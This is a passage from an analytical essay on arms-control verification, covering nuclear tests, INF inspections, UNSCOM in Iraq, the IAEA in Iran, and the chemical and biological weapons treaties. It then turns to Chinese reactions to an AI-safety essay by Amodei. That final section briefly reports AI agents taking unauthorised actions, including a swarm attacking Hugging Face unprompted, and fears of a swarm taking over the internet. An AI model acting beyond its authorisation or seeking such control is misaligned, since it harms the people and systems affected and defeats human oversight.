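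Scientists can improve these estimates, but they cannot say what chance of detection a government should demand. In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990) and a later book, Gallagher studied how governments made that choice. According to Daley, Gallagher argues that technical evidence limits the range of reasonable positions, because instruments have known weaknesses and evasion has drawbacks. Within that range, what counts as "adequate" verification is a political judgment about how much risk to accept, and opponents of an agreement can exploit the remaining doubt.

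The American debate fits this account. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, was willing to accept an imperfect verification system if it discouraged cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad one. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, thought a treaty with some risk of cheating was safer than a world in which every country could test. The Joint Chiefs of Staff worried about verification, but they also argued in April 1963 that only testing "in all environments" could keep America ahead in nuclear weapons. More inspectors could not have resolved that objection, because the Chiefs wanted the United States to keep testing.

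SIPRI attributes much of Washington's growing flexibility to improvements in monitoring from outside Soviet territory, and it is reasonable for a government to lower its demand as its instruments improve. But better instruments did not produce a complete ban. Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismologists had reached the level of detection the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the network proposed in 1958. Governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over three decades and did not agree on the text of a comprehensive treaty until 1996. This record suggests that detection was only one of the obstacles. It does not show that officials' doubts in 1963 were false, because they could not have known how fast seismology would improve.

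### What had changed by 1987

The Soviet Union resisted inspection well into the 1980s. SIPRI quotes a Soviet statement that the country was "categorically opposed" to inspections of the kind America had proposed. A Soviet military journal dismissed NATO's plans for greater openness, then under discussion at a conference in Stockholm, as legalised espionage. But in September 1986 the Soviet Union signed the conference's agreement, which allowed any member to demand an inspection of suspicious military activity on another's territory. The host could refuse only if it had already received three inspections that year.

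The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, went much further. It abolished the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors from each side counted the other's missiles at declared bases and watched them being destroyed. They could return at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. Each side could also station up to 30 monitors at the gates of one factory on the other's territory for as long as 13 years.

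The American monitors went to Votkinsk, west of the Urals, where a state plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike, so the monitors had to check what was leaving the plant without learning more than necessary about a legal weapon. They measured outgoing vehicles and X-rayed part of each missile canister. The Soviet monitors went to Magna, Utah, where a private contractor, Hercules, had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. They could inspect vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile stage, but they had no right to move freely around the plant.

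A decade earlier, such a visit had seemed unlikely to Americans too. SIPRI quotes William Colby, a former director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), who doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would like "Soviet colonels walking through their secret skunk works". By 1987 the United States had dropped its "anytime, anywhere" proposal, which would also have opened its own sites to inspection, and accepted inspections of declared sites only. The American negotiator Paul Nitze had defined "effective" verification in a way that allowed such limits. According to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, his test was whether the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefit. Someone still had to judge which violations were significant, which fits Gallagher's argument.

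Reciprocity alone does not explain why Moscow changed its mind. The INF Treaty paired each intrusion with one on the other side, but earlier proposals were reciprocal too. Kennedy had accepted in his letter to Khrushchev that Soviet inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious event in the United States. Mutual inspections would still reveal more about the Soviet Union, because Soviet analysts could already learn a great deal from American budgets, congressional hearings and trade journals, while American inspectors would see things that no Soviet publication described.

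By the 1980s that imbalance had shrunk, because satellites had been photographing Soviet bases for over twenty years. The Soviet Union also regarded itself as America's military equal, so an inspector was less likely to expose a humiliating weakness. Moscow therefore had less to lose from inspection, but both changes had already happened when SIPRI recorded its refusals in 1985. Gorbachev took office in March of that year, and Soviet policy reversed within about 18 months. He wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West, and he distrusted his generals' arguments for secrecy. Given the timing, his change of policy better explains why Moscow agreed. Reciprocity had more influence on the terms, because it limited American demands and let Gorbachev show critics at home that the Soviet Union had equal rights.

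In 1988 the two countries extended the exchange to their nuclear test sites. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it and doubted that it could measure Soviet tests accurately. In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet specialists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American specialists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, in September. The Americans favoured using a cable in a hole near the nuclear device. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the size of the explosion. Moscow preferred seismic measurement, so the two sides tried both methods.

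The experiment helped the two governments agree on new verification rules in 1990, after which the 1974 treaty came into force. The rules allowed the host to fit devices that stopped the visitors' equipment from picking up details of the weapon's design. The experiment tested only whether visitors could measure an announced explosion, one on each side, which is much easier than finding a secret one. But the Soviet government, which had refused three inspections a year in 1963, was now letting American technicians work beside a nuclear device.

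### Iraq and the inspectors of UNSCOM

Inspections in Iraq began before the dispute over spying, which grew until the inspections collapsed. In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required the country to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its missiles with ranges over 150 kilometres. The Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee all of this except the nuclear work, which it gave to the IAEA. Iraq accepted these terms as a condition of the ceasefire. It had no right to inspect any other country, and sanctions on its oil exports would continue until the Council was satisfied.

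Iraq began hiding things from inspectors at once. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph lorries carrying equipment for enriching uranium. In September, inspectors found documents on a nuclear weapons programme, and Iraqi forces held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days. Iraqi officials accused the team's American leader, David Kay, of working for the CIA.

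UNSCOM's structure made this accusation easy to repeat. It had few staff of its own, so it borrowed specialists whose governments still paid them, and many were American or British. The United States also lent it a U-2, the type of plane that had wrecked the Paris summit. In November 1997 Iraq expelled the American inspectors but offered to let the others stay. Two months later it blocked a team led by Scott Ritter, a former US Marine, and complained that too many of the team's members were American or British.

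Much of the charge proved true. From 1996, UNSCOM inspectors secretly recorded the radio traffic of Iraqi security units, hoping to hear them move material before a visit. They needed help from national intelligence agencies to interpret the recordings. By Ritter's account, the United States took over the operation in 1998 and kept much of what it learned. In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American agents had separately hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's remote camera system and used it for about three years to intercept Iraqi military communications, without telling UNSCOM's leaders. Rolf Ekéus, who ran UNSCOM until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States had also tried to use inspectors to find out where Saddam Hussein was.

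American officials denied using UNSCOM to undermine the Iraqi government. But in December 1998, after the inspectors withdrew, American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days, and their targets included the units that guarded Saddam. Some of those units had also helped to conceal weapons programmes, so inspectors had a legitimate reason to study them. Public evidence does not establish how much information from the inspections guided the bombing. Saddam still faced a serious risk that inspections would help his enemies target him, even if nobody at UNSCOM intended it.

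Iraq's obstruction started about five years before the reported eavesdropping, so spying is not the explanation for it. For the first four of those years, Iraq hid an entire biological weapons programme. It admitted to producing biological weapons only in the summer of 1995, and released a large store of documents after Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected that August. Iraq had also secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 without keeping records that could prove it.

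By the late 1990s, Iraq had much less to hide. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Its remaining secrets included documents, the movements of Saddam and his guards, and the government's hope of reviving some programmes after sanctions ended. After his capture, Saddam told an American interrogator that he had feared Iran discovering Iraq's weakness more than he feared the consequences of keeping inspectors out. Khrushchev had also hidden his country's weakness, and in both cases the other side suspected strength that did not exist.

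The spying charge helped Iraq whether or not it was hiding weapons. It shifted the Security Council's attention from missing weapons to American conduct, an issue on which Russia, France and China were often willing to take Iraq's side. It also let Iraq object to particular inspectors without openly rejecting the Council's demands. When Iraq shut inspectors out of Saddam's palaces, the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, arranged in February 1998 for diplomats to accompany them. Inspectors visited eight palace sites that spring, but Iraq still suspended cooperation in August. This suggests that its complaint about intrusion was partly a pretext.

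Iraq also had less reason to cooperate than the Council's terms implied. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said her government did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. If Iraq expected sanctions to continue even if it complied, it had little to gain from exposing its security forces to a hostile power.

### UNMOVIC

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its inspectors were UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from governments. The UN paid them from its share of Iraq's oil revenue and recruited them from a wider range of countries than UNSCOM had. UNMOVIC's head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, wanted governments to be able to tell the commission where to look, without it sending them information in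 exchange.

These changes addressed much of what had gone wrong at UNSCOM, but Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC for almost three years. It let the inspectors in only in late 2002, under threat of a US invasion. They then carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months, generally with prompt access. Although the commission had changed its staffing, Saddam still accused the inspectors of "pure intelligence work" in a January 2003 speech, citing their interest in the names of Iraqi scientists. UNMOVIC's better design may have made cooperation easier, but its effect can't be separated from that of the threat of invasion.

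### Iran and the IAEA since June 2025

Iran's dispute with the IAEA involves a similar charge, but the sites have been bombed. Israel, joined by the United States, attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) notes that inspectors had been due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the attacks began, and that the IAEA still does not know the plant's exact location. A deal reached in Cairo that September to resume full inspections stalled after Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions, according to Qazinform's *IAEA urges wider access in Iran as Tehran rejects new resolution*. Further strikes followed in the war that began on 28 February 2026, and in September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, as Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports. Inspectors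 visited the Bushehr power station that month but have not reached the bombed sites. They therefore cannot account for the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent that Iran held, by the IAEA's estimate, on 13 June 2025. That is enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further, though the lack of access is not evidence that Iran has diverted it. On 15 November 2026 a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. In La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), he also suggests that the request was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. An inspection could reveal this even if the IAEA did not intend it to, but refusing one also lets Iran keep the fate of the uranium secret and use that as leverage in negotiations. The IAEA has proposed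 a gradual return of inspectors, and Iran has not publicly accepted a timetable.

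## Chemical and drug companies under international inspection

The Soviet, Iraqi and Iranian disputes were mostly about government secrets. Inspectors in a chemical plant or vaccine factory also see the secrets of private companies, and in the United States those companies can lobby the Senate before it votes on a treaty. American companies faced the prospect of such inspections twice in the 1990s. Chemical makers helped write the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and urged the Senate to approve it. Drug makers opposed part of a similar scheme for the Biological Weapons Convention, and in July 2001 the American government rejected the whole scheme.

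### How chemical inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague sends the inspectors. Industry uses many of the same ingredients as weapons makers, so the drafters sorted the chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers the weapons themselves and direct precursors (ingredients one step away from a weapon) with little or no commercial use. Schedule 2 covers direct precursors with limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers indirect precursors that industry uses widely.

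The duties are lighter for chemicals with more civilian use. At an April 1997 hearing, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), Senator Joseph Biden estimated that the rules would cover 11 American facilities under Schedule 1, fewer than 35 under Schedule 2 and about 100 under Schedule 3, which applies only above 30 tons. Up to 1,800 companies that made large amounts of other organic chemicals would mostly just fill in a three-page form giving a plant's location and rough output. Breweries, oil refineries and plastics makers had nothing to declare.

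Routine inspections, which do not imply suspicion, check the declarations and confirm that a plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. The host government and the OPCW agree on ground rules for each site, which the company helps prepare. The Commerce Department expected routine inspections at about 40 American commercial sites each year. The American Chemical Society counts more than 5,500 inspections of all kinds between April 1997 and June 2014, in over 80 countries and at more than 2,000 industrial sites.

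Any member may accuse another of a violation and request a challenge inspection at any site in that member's territory, declared or not. The accuser need not name the exact site until 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country, and it cannot put its own inspector on the team. According to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member governments, can block the request only by a three-quarters majority.

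Challenge inspections are potentially the convention's strongest tool, because they can reach a plant that a cheating government has not declared. But no government requested one in the convention's first 24 years. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the rules without requesting an inspection. On 1 August 2001, the OPCW announced that it had completed a trial challenge inspection in the United States. But the host was willing, so the trial could not show whether a government under real suspicion would open a sensitive site in time.

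In a challenge inspection, the host government negotiates with the inspectors over which places, records and data they may examine. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer their question another way. For example, it might cover a control panel but let them test the waste water. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Samples*, American plant staff may take a sample while the inspectors watch, then give it to the leader of the American host team, who passes it on. The rules also let the host side limit the analysis to listed chemicals and their breakdown products. The US Code's *Procedures for inspections* excludes pricing, personnel, research and patent data from inspections unless the convention requires them.

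Samples can still reveal a lot. Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the senators about mock inspections in which analysts tested soil and water from outside rocket-propellant buildings. They could usually tell what type of propellant the plant made, and they identified some secret ingredients. At one commercial chemical plant, analysts detected a batch at least three weeks after production ended. At another, they identified the product and parts of the process. The propellant tests used techniques that treaty inspectors would not need, but the tests at the commercial plants relied on the inspectors' main instrument. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department replied that escorts had procedures for controlling the equipment and would keep inspectors away from trade secrets. That is a reasonable answer for inspectors who follow the rules, but Bailey also worried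 that a spy might carry off an air sample in a fake ballpoint pen.

### Why chemical companies backed the treaty

The Chemical Manufacturers Association was the main lobby for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its members had more than 90 per cent of American capacity for basic chemicals, according to *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, a summary from the Federation of American Scientists, a group that works on arms control. Politicians did not expect this support. In *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*, Remillard (1997) quotes an association executive who said senators acted surprised every time he tried to sell them the treaty.

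The industry had started with many of the fears that the treaty's opponents still held. In 1989 Will Carpenter of Monsanto said chemical makers had accepted that a good treaty would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential". By 1997 he was a strong supporter, according to Frederick Webber, the association's president. Company representatives had by then joined the drafting sessions, helped to write the rules on inspection and record-keeping, and tested them repeatedly. They won the right to site agreements, and inspectors who wrongly disclosed information would be personally liable. Webber was lobbying for the treaty, so his assurance that these protections were sufficient is weak evidence on its own. The association's letter of support carries more weight because some 40 company executives signed it, including the head of Hercules, which had already hosted Soviet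 inspectors at Magna.

If the United States had stayed outside the convention, the industry would also have lost some trade, because members had to restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members. A senator pointed out in the Congressional Record that the United States had itself fought for these restrictions, to put pressure on hostile states. Webber first estimated that they would cost $600 million a year in exports, then corrected this to between $500 million and $600 million in imports and exports combined. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the committee and opposed the treaty, doubted even the corrected figure, because a large share of the affected exports seemed to come from one pesticide sold mainly to countries outside the treaty. Webber put the industry's exports at over $60 billion, so $600 million would have been about 1 per cent of them. The penalty gave companies a reason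 to want ratification by 29 April, but it looks too small to explain their long support.

Helms also argued that the association did not speak for smaller firms. It had fewer than 200 members, while he expected the treaty to affect at least 3,000 businesses. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, had told the committee that big companies handle regulation more easily, which can protect them from small competitors. The concern was fair, but a separate association of mostly small chemical makers also backed ratification. Some companies feared duties they did not have. The refiner Ultramar Diamond Shamrock expected to spend up to $500,000 a year on paperwork, although refineries were exempt from declarations. The company admitted in its letter to the committee that it did not understand the treaty thoroughly.

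### The limits Congress added

Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997) records that the Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26. The law that put it into effect the following year made it illegal to obstruct an authorised inspection, but also gave the government ways to limit inspections. Under the US Code's *National security exception* (2019), the President may refuse any inspection that he decides may threaten national security. Another section of the Code forbids sending samples to a laboratory abroad. Under the Code, the President may also object to an inspector who he believes would put the country's security or "economic well-being" at risk.

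The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* explains that the right of refusal and the rule on samples were meant to protect national security and commercial information. Supporters of the treaty object that refusing a challenge inspection violates one of its basic premises, and that other countries may use the American limits as an excuse for their own. The rule on samples would matter most in a dispute, because under the convention samples are sent elsewhere only when analysis on site leaves a question open, which is when other governments would most want a laboratory outside the suspected country to test them. In the earlier inequality, the limits lowered L and S for the United States, and they will lower d for everyone if other countries copy them.

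### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, possession and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Its members began negotiating a protocol, or supplementary agreement, in 1995. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Toth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise.

Under the plan, each country would declare every year which facilities could serve either weapons or peaceful work. Inspectors would make non-challenge visits to declared sites to check that the system was transparent or to clear up questions about a declaration. A member that suspected a violation could also request a challenge investigation. In the 2000 draft, a council of member states had to vote for an investigation before it could proceed, whereas a chemical challenge inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to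 stop it.

PhRMA, the American drug makers' association, objected to only part of this plan. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000) sets out a joint position for PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists. Both groups accepted declarations and challenge investigations. PhRMA opposed the non-challenge visits because it thought their value did not justify the risk to trade secrets and a plant's reputation. It also wanted plant managers, instead of the government, to decide what inspectors could see. It wanted companies to approve declarations about their own sites and comment on proposed inspectors.

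A company that makes no weapons has reason to accept challenge inspections and refuse non-challenge visits, even though challenges are more hostile. It can expect never to face a challenge, which requires evidence and a vote, but any declared plant could receive a non-challenge visit.

### Why the United States rejected the protocol

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that his government could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. Much of the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) concerns detection. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and said they changed too often for any list to stay accurate. Inspectors would therefore visit a small sample from an almost random list. He also expected most visits to go to countries with large biological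 industries, which he thought were the least likely to build biological weapons.

Suppose a country has 10,000 sites capable of making weapons, one of which is secretly doing so, and inspectors visit 20 sites a year at random. Their chance of visiting the right one is 0.2 per cent a year, or zero if the government doesn't declare that site and inspectors visit only declared ones. Supporters of the protocol had the more modest aim of making a government less confident that it could hide a weapons programme, which they thought declarations, visits and investigations would together achieve.

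Mahley objected to more than the draft's weak inspections. American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this conclusion means that no level of openness would raise τ to τ_min. At a press conference the same day, printed as *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he added that the United States had considered the convention unverifiable since 1991. If the convention was unverifiable, better protection for secrets could not have saved the protocol.

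The United States had the largest programme for defence against biological weapons that any participant had described, and full declarations would have exposed sensitive parts of it. But exemptions to protect this work would also have let another country hide a weapons programme. A concession to drug companies would not have solved this problem, because the secrets were the government's.

Mahley also thought the protocol endangered company secrets. A plant's capacity can reveal the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment can show why it is more efficient than a rival's. He argued that companies would have to use the draft's protections so often that their caution might look suspicious. A hostile government or a competitor could also make a false allegation, which a company might disprove only after its business had suffered. This last argument was partly an intrusion objection,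 because it depended on the accuser's motives.

Delegations disagreed about export controls, an issue that had little to do with inspectors. The Australia Group, an informal group of countries, coordinates limits on exports that could help others make chemical or biological weapons. Some delegations wanted such arrangements to end for members of the protocol once it took effect. Mahley said the United States would never accept this.

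When reporters asked Mahley whether drug companies had decided the matter, he said that their costs were only one part of the assessment and that he had raised the same problems under the previous administration. Officials have reason to deny that lobbyists swayed them, and Mahley's complaint about non-challenge visits closely matched PhRMA's. But his doubts about detection and his concerns about biodefence and export controls were reasons to reject the protocol whatever the drug companies wanted.

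European Union governments studied the same text and, by Mahley's account, thought it would do more good than harm. In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) called the American decision a huge mistake. Some people in the drug industry also doubted that inspections had to expose secrets. A 2004 report by CSIS, a Washington research centre, described plans for trial inspections drawn up by senior American industry scientists and managers. The trials would test a way to monitor drug plants without revealing trade or defence secrets.

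The United States had also rejected further work on such a protocol. *BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward* (Rissanen, 2001) reported that the other countries decided not to finish it alone. The talks might have failed anyway, because several governments were still holding out for their own demands. When reporters asked for the American alternative, Mahley declined to give details, partly because he feared that somebody would kill a good idea because it looked "made in the United States". He expected the kind of reaction that the experiments on missile cuts and peace plans had measured.

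A quarter of a century later, governments are discussing compliance again. A January 2026 volume on the convention from UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, includes a chapter on China's approach to verification. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, China wants to start by reviewing the protocol work of the 1990s. Iran wants a legally binding agreement and gives priority to technology transfer and an end to sanctions. Russia has revived proposals to list dangerous agents and equipment and to measure quantities. Most Western members reject the quantitative approach, because the same amount may be innocent in a vaccine plant but illegal in a weapons programme. In August 2026, Daley wrote that the convention still had no standing system of international verification.

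### Why the two industries reacted differently

Klotz and colleagues found nearly identical rules for managed access in the chemical treaty and the biological draft, so managed access alone does not explain the difference. Drug makers also did not oppose arms inspections in general. FAS's *Business backs the CWC* quotes letters from PhRMA and the Biotechnology Industry Organization supporting the chemical treaty.

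One difference was that inspectors could tell banned work from permitted work more easily at chemical plants than at biological ones. The main ingredients of chemical weapons are often toxic and corrosive, so making them requires recognisable equipment, and companies do so in a limited number of plants. An undeclared plant of that kind is suspicious in itself. But a fermenter, as Daley points out, may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The chemical treaty could exempt brewers, but if a biological treaty exempted everyone with a fermenter, inspectors would miss much of the work they were looking for.

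Visitors to either kind of plant could learn valuable secrets. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical agreed at the 1997 hearing that a competitor might copy his company's process after seeing how it arranged the production line or what temperatures it used. Biotechnology companies probably had more to lose, because a single strain of bacteria can represent much of a company's investment and a thief can grow more from a few living cells.

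American companies also had more to lose if the United States stayed out of the chemical treaty. That treaty was about to take effect with or without the United States, and its members would then restrict trade with outsiders. The biological protocol depended in practice on American consent, so once the United States refused, there was no agreement that could exclude American companies.

Chemical makers had also spent almost 20 years working with the government on their treaty and had tested its rules in practice. Drug makers advised the government too, but in November 1999, more than four years into the negotiations, a bill in Congress was still proposing trial visits to their plants. More trials might have reduced the industry's fears, but they would not have settled the dispute over export controls or made hidden laboratories easier to find. All these differences favored the chemical treaty,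 so two cases are not enough to tell which mattered most.

### Foreigners or any outsider

Some companies did object to foreign inspectors. Sterling Chemicals, a Texas company, told the Senate committee in a letter that it could not accept a "foreign inspection team" with almost unlimited access to its data. But it also complained that American environmental and workplace-safety officials, who might accompany the team, could use the visit to look for violations of their own rules. A senior Sterling executive had signed the chemical association's letter of support the day before, so the company was not outright opposed.

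PhRMA accepted international investigators under certain conditions, but it did not want the American government to decide what they could see. Drug makers were already used to official inspections of their manufacturing standards, so they did not reject all outsiders. They seem to have cared most about what inspectors were looking for and who controlled access. They also cared who the inspectors were, since PhRMA wanted a say in choosing them, but nobody tested whether companies would have accepted the same visits from an all-American team.

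Helms and his allies put more weight on nationality. He warned that officials from Iran and China might knock on the doors of small American businesses and demand their records. The same difference appears in the rules on samples. According to the Federal Register, everyone who commented on the American sampling rule wanted the analysis done at the plant where possible. That would keep a company's samples out of American laboratories as well as foreign ones, whereas Congress's ban covers only laboratories abroad.

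## China and American-led proposals on AI safety

In an essay published on Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, asked the whole industry to slow down and democratic governments to seek China's cooperation. By Monday, two Chinese ministries had criticised the essay.

### Cooperation with China and controls against it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI systems were increasingly building their own successors, which had made progress much faster since the summer. Second, in July a swarm of agents (AI programs that act on their own) run by his rival OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being told to. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to 12 months.

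Amodei's plan had three steps. Each leading company would admit outside evaluators with nearly as much access as its own staff. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. He added that the steps need not come strictly in this order.

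The last step of Amodei's plan to slow AI development depended on Beijing. *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes him as writing that global pacing "will require cooperation with China". But he also asked Washington to hold China back. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he called for a ban on selling China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and for action against smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express), he also wanted more protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers.

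Amodei connected the two requests by arguing that developers in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, or Chinese projects will pull ahead (summarised in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He thought that would be disastrous because Chinese developers would run risks that American companies were working to prevent and, if they avoided an accident, could dominate the democracies militarily. He therefore wanted to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" (quoted in TechRadar, *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*).

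A simple model makes the reasoning clearer. Let G be the lead in months, and suppose American developers slow to a fraction r of their old speed while Chinese developers carry on as before. The lead then lasts for

G / (1 − r)

months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six or seven months behind. At half speed, a lead of 6.5 months lasts 13 months. If chip controls widened the lead to 12 months, American developers could work at half speed for two years. In this model, the extra time for safety work comes from China's handicap. Amodei could therefore regard chip controls as part of a safety plan, while a Chinese official could regard safety as an excuse for chip controls.

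The model leaves out two problems that Bauschard raises. He objects that "lead" has no single meaning, because one country may have the best AI model while the other has more robots or factories that use AI. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead could convince Beijing that it was running out of time to act, and tempt it to act while it still could. A larger G might then allow more time for safety research but also increase the risk of war.

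Chinese developers would probably slow down too, because they would have less American work to follow. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies closely and learn from their models and proven methods. The American lead would therefore last longer than the formula gives. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies without necessarily needing an agreement with China. If so, Beijing also has less reason to sign one, because it could get some of the benefits of American caution without accepting any limits.

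Amodei thought a global agreement on the pace of AI development was unlikely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he still wanted to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls" (Amodei, 2026). He welcomed the steps the US government had by then taken to set up a hotline with China for AI incidents.

### What the ministries and newspapers replied

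Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said on Monday 14 September, in response to a question about the essay, that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The ministry wanted all parties to work together. In the remarks reported by The Korea Times, Guo objected to how Amodei had described China but did not reject slower development or outside checks.

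The commerce ministry went further, calling the essay more proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports, citing the state-run *Global Times*. This is an intrusion objection. Stan points out that the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as White House policy. On the same Monday, President Trump dismissed efforts to slow AI development as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Washington therefore opposed the part of Amodei's plan that would have restrained American companies. But chip controls were already American policy, so the ministry had some basis for linking the rest of the essay to the government.

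On the Sunday between the essay and these replies, Chen Yixin, a top Chinese security official, published his own. He accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, and warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten political, institutional and ideological security. Amodei was mainly worried about systems that escape human control, whereas Chen's idea of safety seems to include protecting the Communist Party from hostile ideas. Evaluators trying to write one test that covers both men's concerns would soon disagree about what to measure.

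The *Global Times* was harsher than the foreign ministry. Its editorial that Sunday called the essay a "Cold War playbook", packed with provisions to contain China. The next day it quoted three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, complained that Amodei admitted needing China's cooperation while openly trying to widen America's lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, which anyone may download and run. Liu Shaoshan, director of AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as a technology that determines national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

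*China Daily*, another state newspaper, also suspected a commercial motive. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, it accused the American companies of trying to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. It compared their plan to a club "whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". This objection to exclusion is partly fair, because Amodei's plan would have companies in democracies agree on standards among themselves. In the same article, however, the newspaper wanted China and the United States to cooperate on dangers that neither could manage alone, and it welcomed their planned dialogue on AI safety.

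Editors at state newspapers work under party supervision, but their editorials do not commit the government to anything. Foreign readers can miss this difference. For example, Alberto attributes the "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping himself in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* had already applied the phrase to an essay Amodei published in June 2026, so Chinese editors did not need to invent the comparison.

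China's foreign ministry had been making similar complaints for some time. Trend's *Čína sa ohradila voči politizácii technológií a obchodu* records the ministry's earlier answer to Vice-President JD Vance, who had warned other countries against AI partnerships with "authoritarian regimes". The ministry said it attached great importance to AI safety but opposed drawing lines by ideology and stretching the concept of national security.

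Other Chinese complaints are harder to reconcile. China's ambassador to Moscow, Zhang Hanhui, wrote in an earlier column that the United States had left AI uncontrolled to keep its dominance, according to a summary by Inc. Russia. In September 2026 China's commerce ministry saw the same motive behind a proposal to control AI. The complaints could both be true if the United States chose whichever policy kept it ahead. But if it is accused of the same motive whether rules are loose or strict, its negotiators can't easily tell what to change.

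### Dong Ting's argument

The fullest Chinese argument, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), appeared a month before Amodei's essay, so it was not a reaction to him. Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, accepts that advanced models create real dangers in cyber, biological and chemical security. The article opens with a British report of 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled tests. Dong's complaint is about who decides what is safe and who benefits from the decision.

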